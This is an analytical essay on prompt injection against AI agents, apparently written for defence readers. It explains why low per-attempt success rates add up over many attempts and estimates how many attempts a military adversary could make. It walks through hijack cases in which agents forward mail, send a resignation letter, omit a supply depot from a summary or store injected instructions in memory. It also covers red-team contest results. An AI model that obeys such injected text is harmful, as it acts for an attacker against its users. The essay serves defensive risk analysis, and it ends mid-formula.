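# Why low per-attempt prompt injection rates add up against a persistent attacker

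## Prompt injection, AI agents and how attacks are counted

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a scanned document, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The term dates from 2022. With a chatbot that only answers questions, the usual damage is a bad answer. An AI agent can do more harm because it is a language model that can use tools and take actions, such as sending messages, running code or querying databases. If it follows the wrong instruction, it can leak, change or delete data before anyone checks.

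### How an injected instruction reaches a model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes an attack on an agent that manages someone's inbox. The attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction, for example in white letters on a white background, to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. Nothing happens until the owner asks for a summary of the inbox. The agent then opens the email along with the rest and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. Anthropic points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

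A user can set off an attack with an unrelated request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own testing in which an automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox. The user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent came across the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

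The same attack could be hidden in captured military documents. Suppose soldiers take two boxes of papers from an abandoned command post. A technician scans them, and an AI agent working for the intelligence staff translates and summarises the pages and enters names and locations in a database. The enemy expected to lose the post and left a paragraph of small print in the second box, telling any software that processed the page to leave one supply depot out of the summary. The enemy doesn't have to log in to anything, and disconnecting the network from the internet doesn't help, because omitting the depot requires no outgoing connection.

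A job applicant can already use hidden text in a CV to tell the recruiter's screening model to approve it for interview. David C gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which someone with no access to the system writes something that the system later processes.

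A language model can follow instructions hidden in a stranger's text because the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the tools bring back arrive as one continuous run of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the run, and repeats. It has no internal separation between commands and data. David C contrasts this with a database, where a programmer can separate the two so that the database engine never executes a customer's name as a command, whatever the customer types.

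The old telephone network had a similar problem because it carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that AT&T fixed this by redesigning the network to carry control signals on a separate channel. Current language models have no separate channel for control signals.

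Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that mark it as coming from the user, from a tool or from the model itself, and they train the model to give the user's text more authority than a tool's. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these labels matter. They trained small classifiers on the internal activations of several models, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. Then they gave the models text that was written like a user's request but labelled as tool output. In three of the models, the classifiers still put the probability that it was user text at 79 to 88 percent. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifiers measured the least of this confusion between roles to 70 percent where they measured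 the most.

Models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, which an attacker controls. Training can teach a model to ignore most injected instructions, but it doesn't make the label for who is speaking a reliable security boundary, and David C thinks there may never be one. OpenAI, which sells agents and so has an incentive to be optimistic about them, wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". If that is right, the success rate of these attacks will stay above zero, and its size matters a good deal.

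### The user as victim, and the user as attacker

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, a confusion that Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains about in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. In jailbreaking, the user writes a prompt meant to make the model break its own rules, for instance to get it to explain how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the attacker as a third party. Usage varies, and Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as prompt injection too. They call the kind in which a web page or document takes over an agent "agent hijacking".

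For a military, jailbreaking and prompt injection differ partly in who can carry them out. A jailbreaker needs a login, so he is an insider whom the organisation can identify and punish, whereas someone attempting prompt injection only needs the agent to read what he wrote.

Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking in what the attacker asks for. In a jailbreak, the attacker usually asks for something forbidden, which a model can learn to refuse. An injected instruction such as "Forward these messages" would be fine if the owner of the inbox gave it. It is wrong only because it came from someone else, and models are bad at tracking where instructions come from.

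### Attempts, scenarios and success

An attempt occurs each time an agent reads an injected instruction. Material that no agent opens doesn't count. If an attacker sends a thousand emails and 300 recipients ask their agents for a summary that includes the email, the attacker has made 300 attempts. If one agent reads the same email twice, that counts as two attempts.

A scenario is a test case with a fixed task, set of tools and attacker goal, and testers usually attack it many times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers 41 scenarios from a public hacking competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of one marketing email. The attacker's goal is to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave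 it out of the summary.

The per-attempt success rate, p, is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The cumulative success probability is the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, and it grows with n. A user wondering about one suspicious email needs the per-attempt rate, while someone defending a headquarters against a campaign needs the cumulative probability.

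Both numbers depend on more than the model. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* mentions a real email attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked 50 percent of the time in testing when the user made one particular request about the day's emails. The rate could have been quite different with another request or another safeguard in front of the model. Even with the same request, the same email failed half the time, so a single failure doesn't prove that an email is harmless.

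Testers also differ in what they count as a success. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the agent calls the exact tool the attacker wanted, with almost exactly the intended arguments. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues required the agent to carry out the harmful action and not mention it in its final answer to the user. Under that rule, an attack fails if the agent leaks a file and then tells the user, even though the attacker still gets the file.

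The measured success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all tries, which gives about 3.2 percent. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8 percent. Tries are the better denominator for estimating p, the per-attempt success rate, because the agent read the injected text every time.

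Counting scenarios instead of attempts produces the largest gap. The invented test below has five scenarios with ten attempts at each, where 1 marks a success and 0 a failure.

| Scenario | Attempts 1 to 10 | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise an inbox | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Book a meeting | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Review some code | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Process a captured document | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 2 |
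| Research a question on the web | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

Two of the 50 attempts succeeded, so the attempt-level rate is 4 percent. One of the five scenarios had at least one successful attempt, so the scenario-level rate is 20 percent. Both figures describe the same test accurately, so a vendor could put the first in a press release and a critic could put the second in a headline.

The 4 percent average doesn't match the rate in any of the five scenarios. Attacks never succeeded in four of them, but succeeded in two of ten attempts (20 percent) in the captured document scenario. An attacker interested only in captured documents therefore has much better odds than the average suggests.

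The 20 percent figure means little without the number of attempts per scenario. If the testers had stopped after two attempts per scenario, they would have reported zero. Further attempts can raise the scenario-level rate but not lower it, because a scenario still counts as a success for the attacker even if later attempts fail. The attempt-level rate can rise or fall. For example, ten more failures in every row would halve it to 2 percent.

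Real tests show an even wider gap between the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model there, succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts but in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The literature uses one name for both quantities, so any percentage quoted without its denominator deserves suspicion. "Attack success rate" means a share of attempts in Dziemian and colleagues' paper and a share of scenarios in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Anthropic reports both figures for one test of coding agents, which had 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. For another test, it gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within one, ten or fifteen attempts. That format is probably the most useful because it states the number of tries.

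### AI agents in the US military

In December 2025, the US Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was the first, and Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed on August 31, 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Claude is not on the portal because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Published tests of Claude are therefore only indirect evidence about the models available on the portal.

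Use of GenAI.mil has grown fast, but the reported counts are inconsistent. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published two days later, has a headline figure that is hard to reconcile with the first. Earlier in the year, an official put the number of agents that personnel had built on the portal at 100,000. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page that discusses Google's own agent-building tool, puts the number above half a million. It isn't clear how many of these agents can take actions and how many are saved instructions for answering questions.

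Most of this is office work on unclassified networks, but the official whom Harper quotes said the department would also put frontier models, the most capable ones available, on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programs, which have even tighter controls. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a pilot of an AI system that helps decide how to classify information. The pilot is to begin within six months. The department has a backlog of roughly 140 million pages of paper documents, according to an official notice about the system cited in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Nobody has announced which models the pilot will use.

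Some of the projects are closer to combat. Tucker (2026) reported on one in June, in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's hacking operations, is developing a platform codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE for AI agents that would move through an adversary's computer systems and "neutralize" targets there, according to *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). Biddle based this account on documents that the command circulated to possible contractors. One of the documents describes the program as primarily offensive.

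Such an agent would do much of its reading on the enemy's machines, where the enemy can put any text in the files and logs and leave it there indefinitely. Even if each injection attempt has only a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises as the enemy keeps trying.

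## The chance of at least one success in many attempts

Willison writes in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”* that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade," because an attacker will find whatever gets through the remaining 1 percent. He was responding to an article in *The Economist* that urged AI engineers to copy the Victorians, who built with extra strength because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison mostly agrees with this as engineering advice but rejects it for security because an attacker, unlike bad iron, searches for the weakest part of a system.

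In full, the argument runs:

1. Each attempt has some chance, p, of succeeding.
2. The attacker can make many attempts.
3. Failed attempts neither protect the target nor stop the attacker.
4. One success does serious harm.
5. Therefore a low p does not mean a low risk.

The same attack can fail on one attempt and succeed on another because a language model's output can vary even when its input doesn't. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describe repeating five attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The average success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt at each attack to 80 percent after 25. They conclude that an attacker who can easily repeat an attack is more likely to succeed eventually.

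The argument also holds only if p is above zero for the attacker's specific goal. If an agent has no tool for sending emails, no number of injected instructions will make it send one.

An attacker's total chance of success depends heavily on what happens after each failure. A thief who guesses a bank card's four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and the card locks after three wrong guesses, so the thief's total chance is 3 in 10,000. If the card never locked, the thief could try every PIN. An agent that ignores an injected paragraph normally carries on to the next document. Unless a detector flags the paragraph and someone acts on the warning, the attacker loses only that paragraph and can try again.

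Lorica (2026) argues in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* that AI agents used as attackers lose almost nothing by dropping a failed approach and trying another. The title refers to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the attacking agents took over four and a half days. The break-in shows how long an automated attacker can keep going. But the count covers every kind of action in a hacking campaign, so it is little help in estimating how many injected instructions an agent would read.

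The idea that one success is enough is older than AI. In 1984 the IRA tried to kill Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, with a bomb in a hotel. Afterwards it said in a statement, reprinted in the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always." Police caught the man who planted the bomb, but someone who hides text in a document risks much less.

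The harm from one successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. The five goals in NIST's test ranged from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program, and their success rates differed widely. To estimate the risk of a particular harm, p must be the success rate for that harm, not the average over all five.

### Deriving the formula

The chance of at least one success is easier to calculate by finding the chance that every attempt fails and subtracting it from 1. Successes can occur in many combinations, such as on the first attempt only, on the second only, or on both, but there is only one way for every attempt to fail.

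If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells nothing about the others. The chance that two attempts both fail is then (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one succeeds, so:

**cumulative success probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

With p at 1 percent, each attempt has a 99 percent chance of failing. The chance of an unbroken run of failures shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each time:

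| Attempts (n) | Chance that all fail | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 2 | 98.01% | 1.99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| 69 | 49.98% | 50.02% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| 299 | 4.95% | 95.05% |
| 459 | 0.99% | 99.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed to reach a cumulative probability c of at least one success is log(1 − c) / log(1 − p), rounded up. For p = 1 percent and c = 95 percent, the formula gives 298.07, so the attacker needs 299 attempts.

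An attacker who makes 100 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, will succeed once on average but is not certain to succeed at all. If many attackers made 100 attempts each, about 37 percent would have no success, 37 percent would have exactly one, and 26 percent would have two or more.

A 1 percent success rate is realistic for a commercial product. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it tested the model in its browser extension against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. With the new safeguards, 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded. If each attempt independently succeeded at that rate, the attacker would have a 76 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Anthropic wrote that a 1 percent rate "still represents meaningful risk".

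*LaCache* (2026), a paper about software that saves a chatbot's answers and reuses them for similar questions, applies the same formula to an attacker who can plant several malicious entries. At a success rate of 0.42 percent per entry, the formula predicts a 19.02 percent chance of success with 50 entries, and a simulation gave 19.01 percent. The attacker would need about 164 entries for a 50 percent chance. But the simulation drew entries at random from a pool and put each one back before the next draw, which made the draws independent. The close match therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that a real attacker's attempts are independent.

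Attempts often aren't independent, and measured success rates can fall well below what the formula gives. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures showing that attacks on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time on one attempt and 20.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts, where the formula would give 38 percent.

### Other success rates and numbers of attempts

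The next table applies the formula to success rates from one in ten to one in a million.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | >99.999% | >99.999% | >99.999% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | >99.999% | >99.999% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% | >99.999% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
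| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Each row has nearly the same numbers as the one before it, shifted one column to the right, because dividing p by ten and multiplying n by ten leaves the risk almost unchanged.

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. For even odds of at least one success, an attacker needs 69 attempts against an agent that resists 99 percent of them, 693 against one that resists 99.9 percent, and 6,932 against one that resists 99.99 percent. Each extra nine multiplies the attempts needed by about ten. Extra nines therefore protect very well against someone who can only get a few dozen documents in front of the agent, but much less against someone with a script that writes and sends emails all night.

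### Two shortcuts

Multiplying the number of attempts, n, by the success rate per attempt, p, gives the expected number of successes. When that number is well below 1, it approximates the chance of at least one success. For 50 attempts at 0.1 percent each, np is 0.05, which gives an estimate of 5 percent, and the exact chance is 4.9 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to flood risk. The US government bases its flood insurance program on the "100-year flood", which has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, calculates that a house within reach of such a flood has a 26 percent chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. The shortcut of multiplying 1 percent by 30 gives 30 percent, which is too high because it counts repeat floods that don't change whether the house floods at least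 once.

The shortcut np can overstate the risk but never understate it, even if the attempts aren't independent. This requires only that p be the true average success rate over all n attempts. Every successful campaign has at least one successful attempt, so the share of campaigns that succeed can't be larger than the average number of successes per campaign, which is np. A defender who gets np down to 1 percent has therefore limited the chance of any success to at most 1 percent, whether or not the attempts are independent.

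The average wait for a first success is 1/p attempts, or 100 when p is 1 percent, but individual waits vary widely. At that rate, half of all attackers would succeed within 69 attempts, while about one in twenty would still have no success after 298. Floods are similarly irregular. According to USGS, the gaps between "10-year floods" on the Embarras River in Illinois ranged from 4 to 28 years over 98 years of records.

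The measured number of attempts before a first success varies even more for prompt injection. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a contest in which teams tried to get malicious emails past an email agent's defences. Teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before succeeding against a text classifier, and 506 against a language model acting as a judge. The average of 89 had a spread of plus or minus 426. If every submission had the same chance of success, the spread would be about as large as the average, so some teams or stages of the contest must have had much better odds than others. These averages leave out the teams that never succeeded, so they make the defences look weaker than they were.

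### The success rate a defender needs

A defender usually starts with an acceptable level of risk and wants to know how low p has to be. If the highest acceptable cumulative probability over n attempts is e, rearranging the formula gives a maximum p of 1 − (1 − e)^(1/n), which is very close to e/n when e is small.

If a headquarters will accept a 1 percent chance that an enemy hijacks its document agent at any point in a campaign, and expects the agent to read 1,000 injected instructions, then the success rate per attempt, p, has to be about 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000. An agent that resists 99.9 percent of attempts has a success rate 100 times too high. The overall risk, e, that an institution should accept will be different for a shopping assistant than for a weapon.

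By the same relation, a defender can tolerate about e/p attempts. The lowest single-attempt rate that Schneier quotes is 0.2 percent, for Claude Opus 5. At that rate, five independent attempts bring the total chance of success to about 1 percent, which is the headquarters' limit. At 1 percent per attempt, a single attempt reaches that limit.

For larger values of e, the approximation is slightly too strict, so a defender who uses it errs on the safe side. With e at 50 percent and 1,000 attempts, e/n is 0.05 percent, while the exact value is 0.069 percent.

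### After a long run of failures

Suppose each injection attempt against an agent has a fixed 1 percent chance of success, and the agent has ignored 500 attempts in a row. The 501st attempt still has a 1 percent chance of success, because the streak doesn't make the agent safer or a success overdue.

The chance of 500 failures followed by a success is 0.99^500 × 0.01. Dividing this by the chance of the 500 failures, 0.99^500, gives the chance of success on the next attempt given that those failures have already happened, which is 0.01.

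Before the campaign began, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts was 99.3 percent, so this agent was lucky to resist them all. That doesn't lower the chance of at least one success in the next 500 attempts, which is also 99.3 percent.

This assumes that p is 1 percent and stays there. In practice nobody knows p exactly, and 500 straight failures would be good reason to suspect it was lower than 1 percent all along. An attacker who learns from each failure could also raise p.

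### One document and a thousand readers

One poisoned web page read by 1,000 agents counts as 1,000 attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the page hijacks at least one agent is 99.996 percent, and the expected number of hijacked agents is ten.

However, the outcomes may not be independent. Many of the agents may run the same model behind the same safeguards, so an injection that works on one is likely to work on others. In the extreme case, the page hijacks either all of the agents or none. The chance of at least one success is then only 1 percent, but a success would hijack all 1,000 agents at once, so the expected number of hijacked agents is still ten.

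Real cases lie between these two. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, separates attempts on randomly chosen targets from repeated attempts on one target because the risk grows differently in each.

Whether independent or correlated outcomes are worse for the defender depends on the attacker's goal. If all the agents have access to the same secret file, one hijacked agent is enough to leak it, so independent outcomes favour the attacker. Correlated outcomes favour an attacker who wants to hide a supply depot. Suppose 1,000 staff officers ask their agents to summarise the same captured document. If ten summaries leave the depot out, somebody will probably notice because the other 990 include it, but nobody will notice if all 1,000 leave it out.

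### Attacks that need several successes

For some attacks, one success is enough. Hiding the depot takes a single innocuous instruction. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) note in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that when injected text asks for something the model would normally do, getting it in front of the model may be enough.

Other attacks work only if several steps all succeed. For example, one agent might read incoming documents, a second might be able to open secret files and a third might be able to send messages outside. To steal a file, an attacker has to get an instruction through all three. If each step has a 1 percent chance of success and the steps are independent, a single try succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. After 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1 percent, compared with 99.996 percent for a one-step attack with a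 1 percent chance per try. The attacker would need about 693,000 tries for a 50 percent chance of success.

*The Great Pretender* (2026), another paper on jailbreaks, similarly distinguishes two ways of scoring repeated attempts. An "OR" rule requires at least one attempt to succeed, and an "AND" rule requires all of them to. The file theft combines the two, because all three steps have to work in the same try, but only one try has to work.

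The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the steps are independent. If one agent accepts a stranger's text as a command and passes it on, the next agent receives it from within the system and may be more likely to follow it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested attacks on a system of several agents, with 50 tries for each type of attack. Injections passed from one agent to another succeeded 31 percent of the time. Cascading attacks, which turn the compromise of one agent into a failure of the whole system, succeeded 28 percent of the time. Two independent steps at 31 percent each would both succeed only about 10 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of attack used different methods, but it suggests that small probabilities shouldn't be multiplied without checking whether the steps are independent.

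The attacker's odds also depend on whether they have to start again after a failure. In the one-in-a-million calculation, an attacker who gets past two agents and fails at the third goes back to the beginning. Suppose instead that each success lasts. The attacker then needs about 100 attempts on average to pass each of the three agents, or 300 in total instead of a million. The chance of finishing within 1,000 attempts rises from 0.1 percent to 99.7 percent.

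Attackers can make a success last. An injected instruction can make an agent save further instructions in its long-term memory, and the software then loads them into every later conversation. SpAIware, a 2024 attack on ChatGPT, did this. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 published attacks and incidents from 2023 to January 2026. In 12 of the 21 from 2025 and 2026, the malicious instructions persisted beyond a single use of the model.

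By their count, 22 of the 36 attacks had four or five stages. More stages don't necessarily make an attack less likely to succeed, because one piece of text can carry both an injection and a jailbreak, so two stages don't always mean two separate chances to fail. The collection also includes only attacks that worked, so it can't be used to estimate how often the later stages stop one.

Extra stages still give the defender more places to intervene. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an essay in the legal and security publication *Lawfare*, makes this case to a general audience. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, quotes the essay's advice to assume that the initial injection will succeed and to break the chain later. One way to do that is to stop the attacker's progress from carrying over between attempts. In the file theft example,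 wiping every agent's memory after each attempt would send the attacker back to the first agent and raise the average number of attempts from 300 to about a million.

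## How many attempts a military adversary gets

Whether an attacker can make 300 attempts, or a million, depends on how much text they can get in front of an agent and on what happens after each failure. There seems to be no public count of injected instructions aimed at military agents. The nearest evidence comes from other campaigns that filled a channel with false material, mainly the Pravda network of pro-Russian propaganda websites and the spoofing of ship positions. These give a sense of how much material a hostile state can produce and how long it can keep going, but since neither was a prompt injection campaign, they don't show how often an agent would follow injected instructions.

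### Planted and captured documents

Armies planted false papers long before anyone used language models to read them. In Vietnam, American forces left "lost" documents where enemy scouts would find them, according to the U.S. Army's *Controlling the information space*. Captured papers are persuasive because their owners supposedly never meant anyone else to see them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Document Exploitation as a New Intelligence Discipline* quotes an Army colonel who thought this was the real value of captured material. An enemy who expects its papers to be captured can exploit that trust.

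Planting paper documents takes far more work than planting digital files. Someone has to print each page, carry it and leave it somewhere the other side will search, so a retreating unit might manage a few hundred pages. Copying 10,000 files onto a laptop or a flash drive takes minutes, and any armed group that expects to lose a building could do it.

Benson (2023) reported in *65 Million Digital Files, Half-Million Documents* that Israeli forces had seized 65 million digital files and half a million paper documents from Hamas by late December 2023. The Washington Times (2023) dates the start of the collection to October 27, so the average was about a million files a day. In a haul of that size, 10,000 planted files would be one in 6,500. They would be hard to spot, but many of them might also go unread.

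Language models already read files from recovered devices. Riverside Research's *Augmenting Foreign Materiel Exploitation* describes a prototype for a US Air Force intelligence squadron in which models translate, summarise and tag such files.

### Emails and other messages

An extra email costs almost nothing to send and requires only the recipient's address, which recruiting, procurement and press offices publish. A state, a criminal group or one person with a script could send thousands.

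The defender also has more control over messages than over any other channel. Mail filters discard many messages before anyone sees them, and they are good at spotting thousands of near-identical ones from one sender. The defender can easily block that sender, although the attacker can get a new address with little effort.

### Web pages

Prompt injection already happens at scale on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two services that scan the internet, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections, and one template, which tells the model to write a story, appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to two hosts. A site owner writes the instruction once and the server adds it to every page, so each additional page takes almost no effort.

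Most of the people who wrote these injections were site owners rather than spies, and they wanted to annoy the companies that scrape their sites, protect their data or improve their reputation. Google also searched archived web pages and found mostly pranks, experiments and marketing, with little sophistication. But it found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, and it expects the number to keep growing as attackers use AI agents to automate their work.

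The Pravda network gives an idea of what a better-funded publisher could do. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a count by the watchdog NewsGuard, reported by Meduza (2025). Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes researchers who say that one click could translate an article and post it on dozens of sites. Pulse-Z reported that the network published about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day by May 2025. Its 2024 figure conflicts with NewsGuard's, which works out to nearly 10,000 a day. At 23,000 articles a day, a network that put an injected instruction in every article would publish 10,000 injected instructions in under eleven hours.

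According to an article in War on the Rocks, military planners increasingly depend on social media and online news to understand civilian populations and track what adversaries are telling those populations. An agent that gathers this material for planners would read pages that anyone can write.

### Radio, ship broadcasts and intercepted traffic

Large ships have to broadcast their identity, position, speed and voyage details by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Some of this is text the crew can change. During the 2026 war with Iran, a fuel tanker crossed the Strait of Hormuz while identifying itself as "Muslim Vsl Turkish", presumably to avoid attack (Fortune, 2026).

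Pranksters then began using the same fields. Seatrade Maritime News' *The rise of AIS ‘trolling’ in the Strait of Hormuz* describes broadcasts from vessels with names like Jersey Devil 404 and Dead Wallet Crew, some of which may not exist. Nobody has credibly claimed responsibility. Anyone who can broadcast a fake name can put an instruction to a language model in the same fields, but the name and destination fields hold only 20 characters each, and a separate safety message holds about 160.

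Spoofing a ship's GPS affects far more vessels at once. A transmitter sends a counterfeit satellite signal stronger than the real one, and every ship in the area computes and broadcasts a false position. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) looked for spoofing in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, covering late November 2024 to early February 2025. They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. At the start of the Iran war, interference affected more than 1,100 vessels in the Gulf within 24 hours, according to Windward's *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf*.

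These numbers are a poor guide to how many instructions someone could inject by radio. A false GPS signal changes coordinates but can't add words to a ship's broadcast. Some of the damage may not have been deliberate. In May 2026 tracking data showed about 120 ships in a circle on dry land near Abu Dhabi, which Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) attributes to probable signal jamming. The prank ship names affected far fewer vessels but are a closer parallel to prompt injection.

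Intercepted conversations can also carry injections. An army that knows the enemy is listening can have an operator read out a script, and if the enemy uses software to transcribe the traffic, a model can then read the script as text. The US Army's history of deception in Vietnam mentions deceptive radio broadcasts alongside the lost documents. Israeli military intelligence has since built its own language model for surveillance, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

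Playing a recording a thousand times takes little more effort than playing it once. However, a transmitter reveals its location, a poor transcription may garble the instruction, and a human listener would find it odd to hear a radio operator addressing an AI.

### From material sent to attempts made

Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 documents, each with an injected instruction. The other side collects 5 percent of them, or 500. An agent with tools useful to the attacker reads 10 percent of those, which leaves 50 attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 39 percent.

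The percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the other side collects only 0.5 percent of the documents, the attacker gets five attempts and a 5 percent chance of success. With the original percentages, the attacker needs 69 attempts for even odds, which means planting 13,800 documents. An attacker copying files could easily add the extra 3,800, but one planting paper documents probably couldn't manage even the first 10,000.

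Real campaigns lose a lot of material on the way to a model, sometimes for trivial reasons. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) checked how much propaganda had reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. In November 2024, the archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000, although the site's total output had grown much faster. The archive also held many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, but the ones DFRLab checked contained no article text because Glassbridge's pages load it with a script and the archive's crawler doesn't run scripts.

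An archive of training data isn't an agent, and an agent using an ordinary browser would have seen the Glassbridge articles. But an attacker still has to guess how the other side will process the material. White text on a white background, for example, works in an email but disappears when someone prints and scans the page.

Published tests usually don't measure how often a model encounters a planted attack. For its browser test, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always encountered the attack. That is the right way to measure p, the success rate per attempt, but an attacker would have to plant far more than 100 documents to get the 100 attempts a tester gets.

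An attacker can improve the odds of being read by writing about whatever the other side is searching for, such as a commander's name or the coordinates of a bridge. Publishing a lot also helps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 919 outside websites with pages linking to articles from the Pravda network, and thinks the network's output helped it reach researchers and writers looking for sources on Russian affairs.

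The share that agents read will probably rise anyway, because there aren't enough people to do the reading. "We are drowning in data," an American colonel said of the modern battlefield, in a news report reposted by Business News Orange County (2026). The troops in the exercise he was discussing used an AI system to sort the data.

### Detection as a race

So far, failed attempts have had no consequences for the attacker. Suppose instead that the defender catches each failed attempt with probability d, and that catching one ends the whole campaign. The attacker then has to succeed before getting caught.

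Each attempt has three possible outcomes:

- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and the defender ends the campaign, with probability (1 − p)d.
- It fails and nothing happens, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d).

After the last outcome the attacker tries again with the same odds as before, so it only delays the result. If the attacker never runs out of material, the race ends in either a success or a capture, and the chance of a success is:

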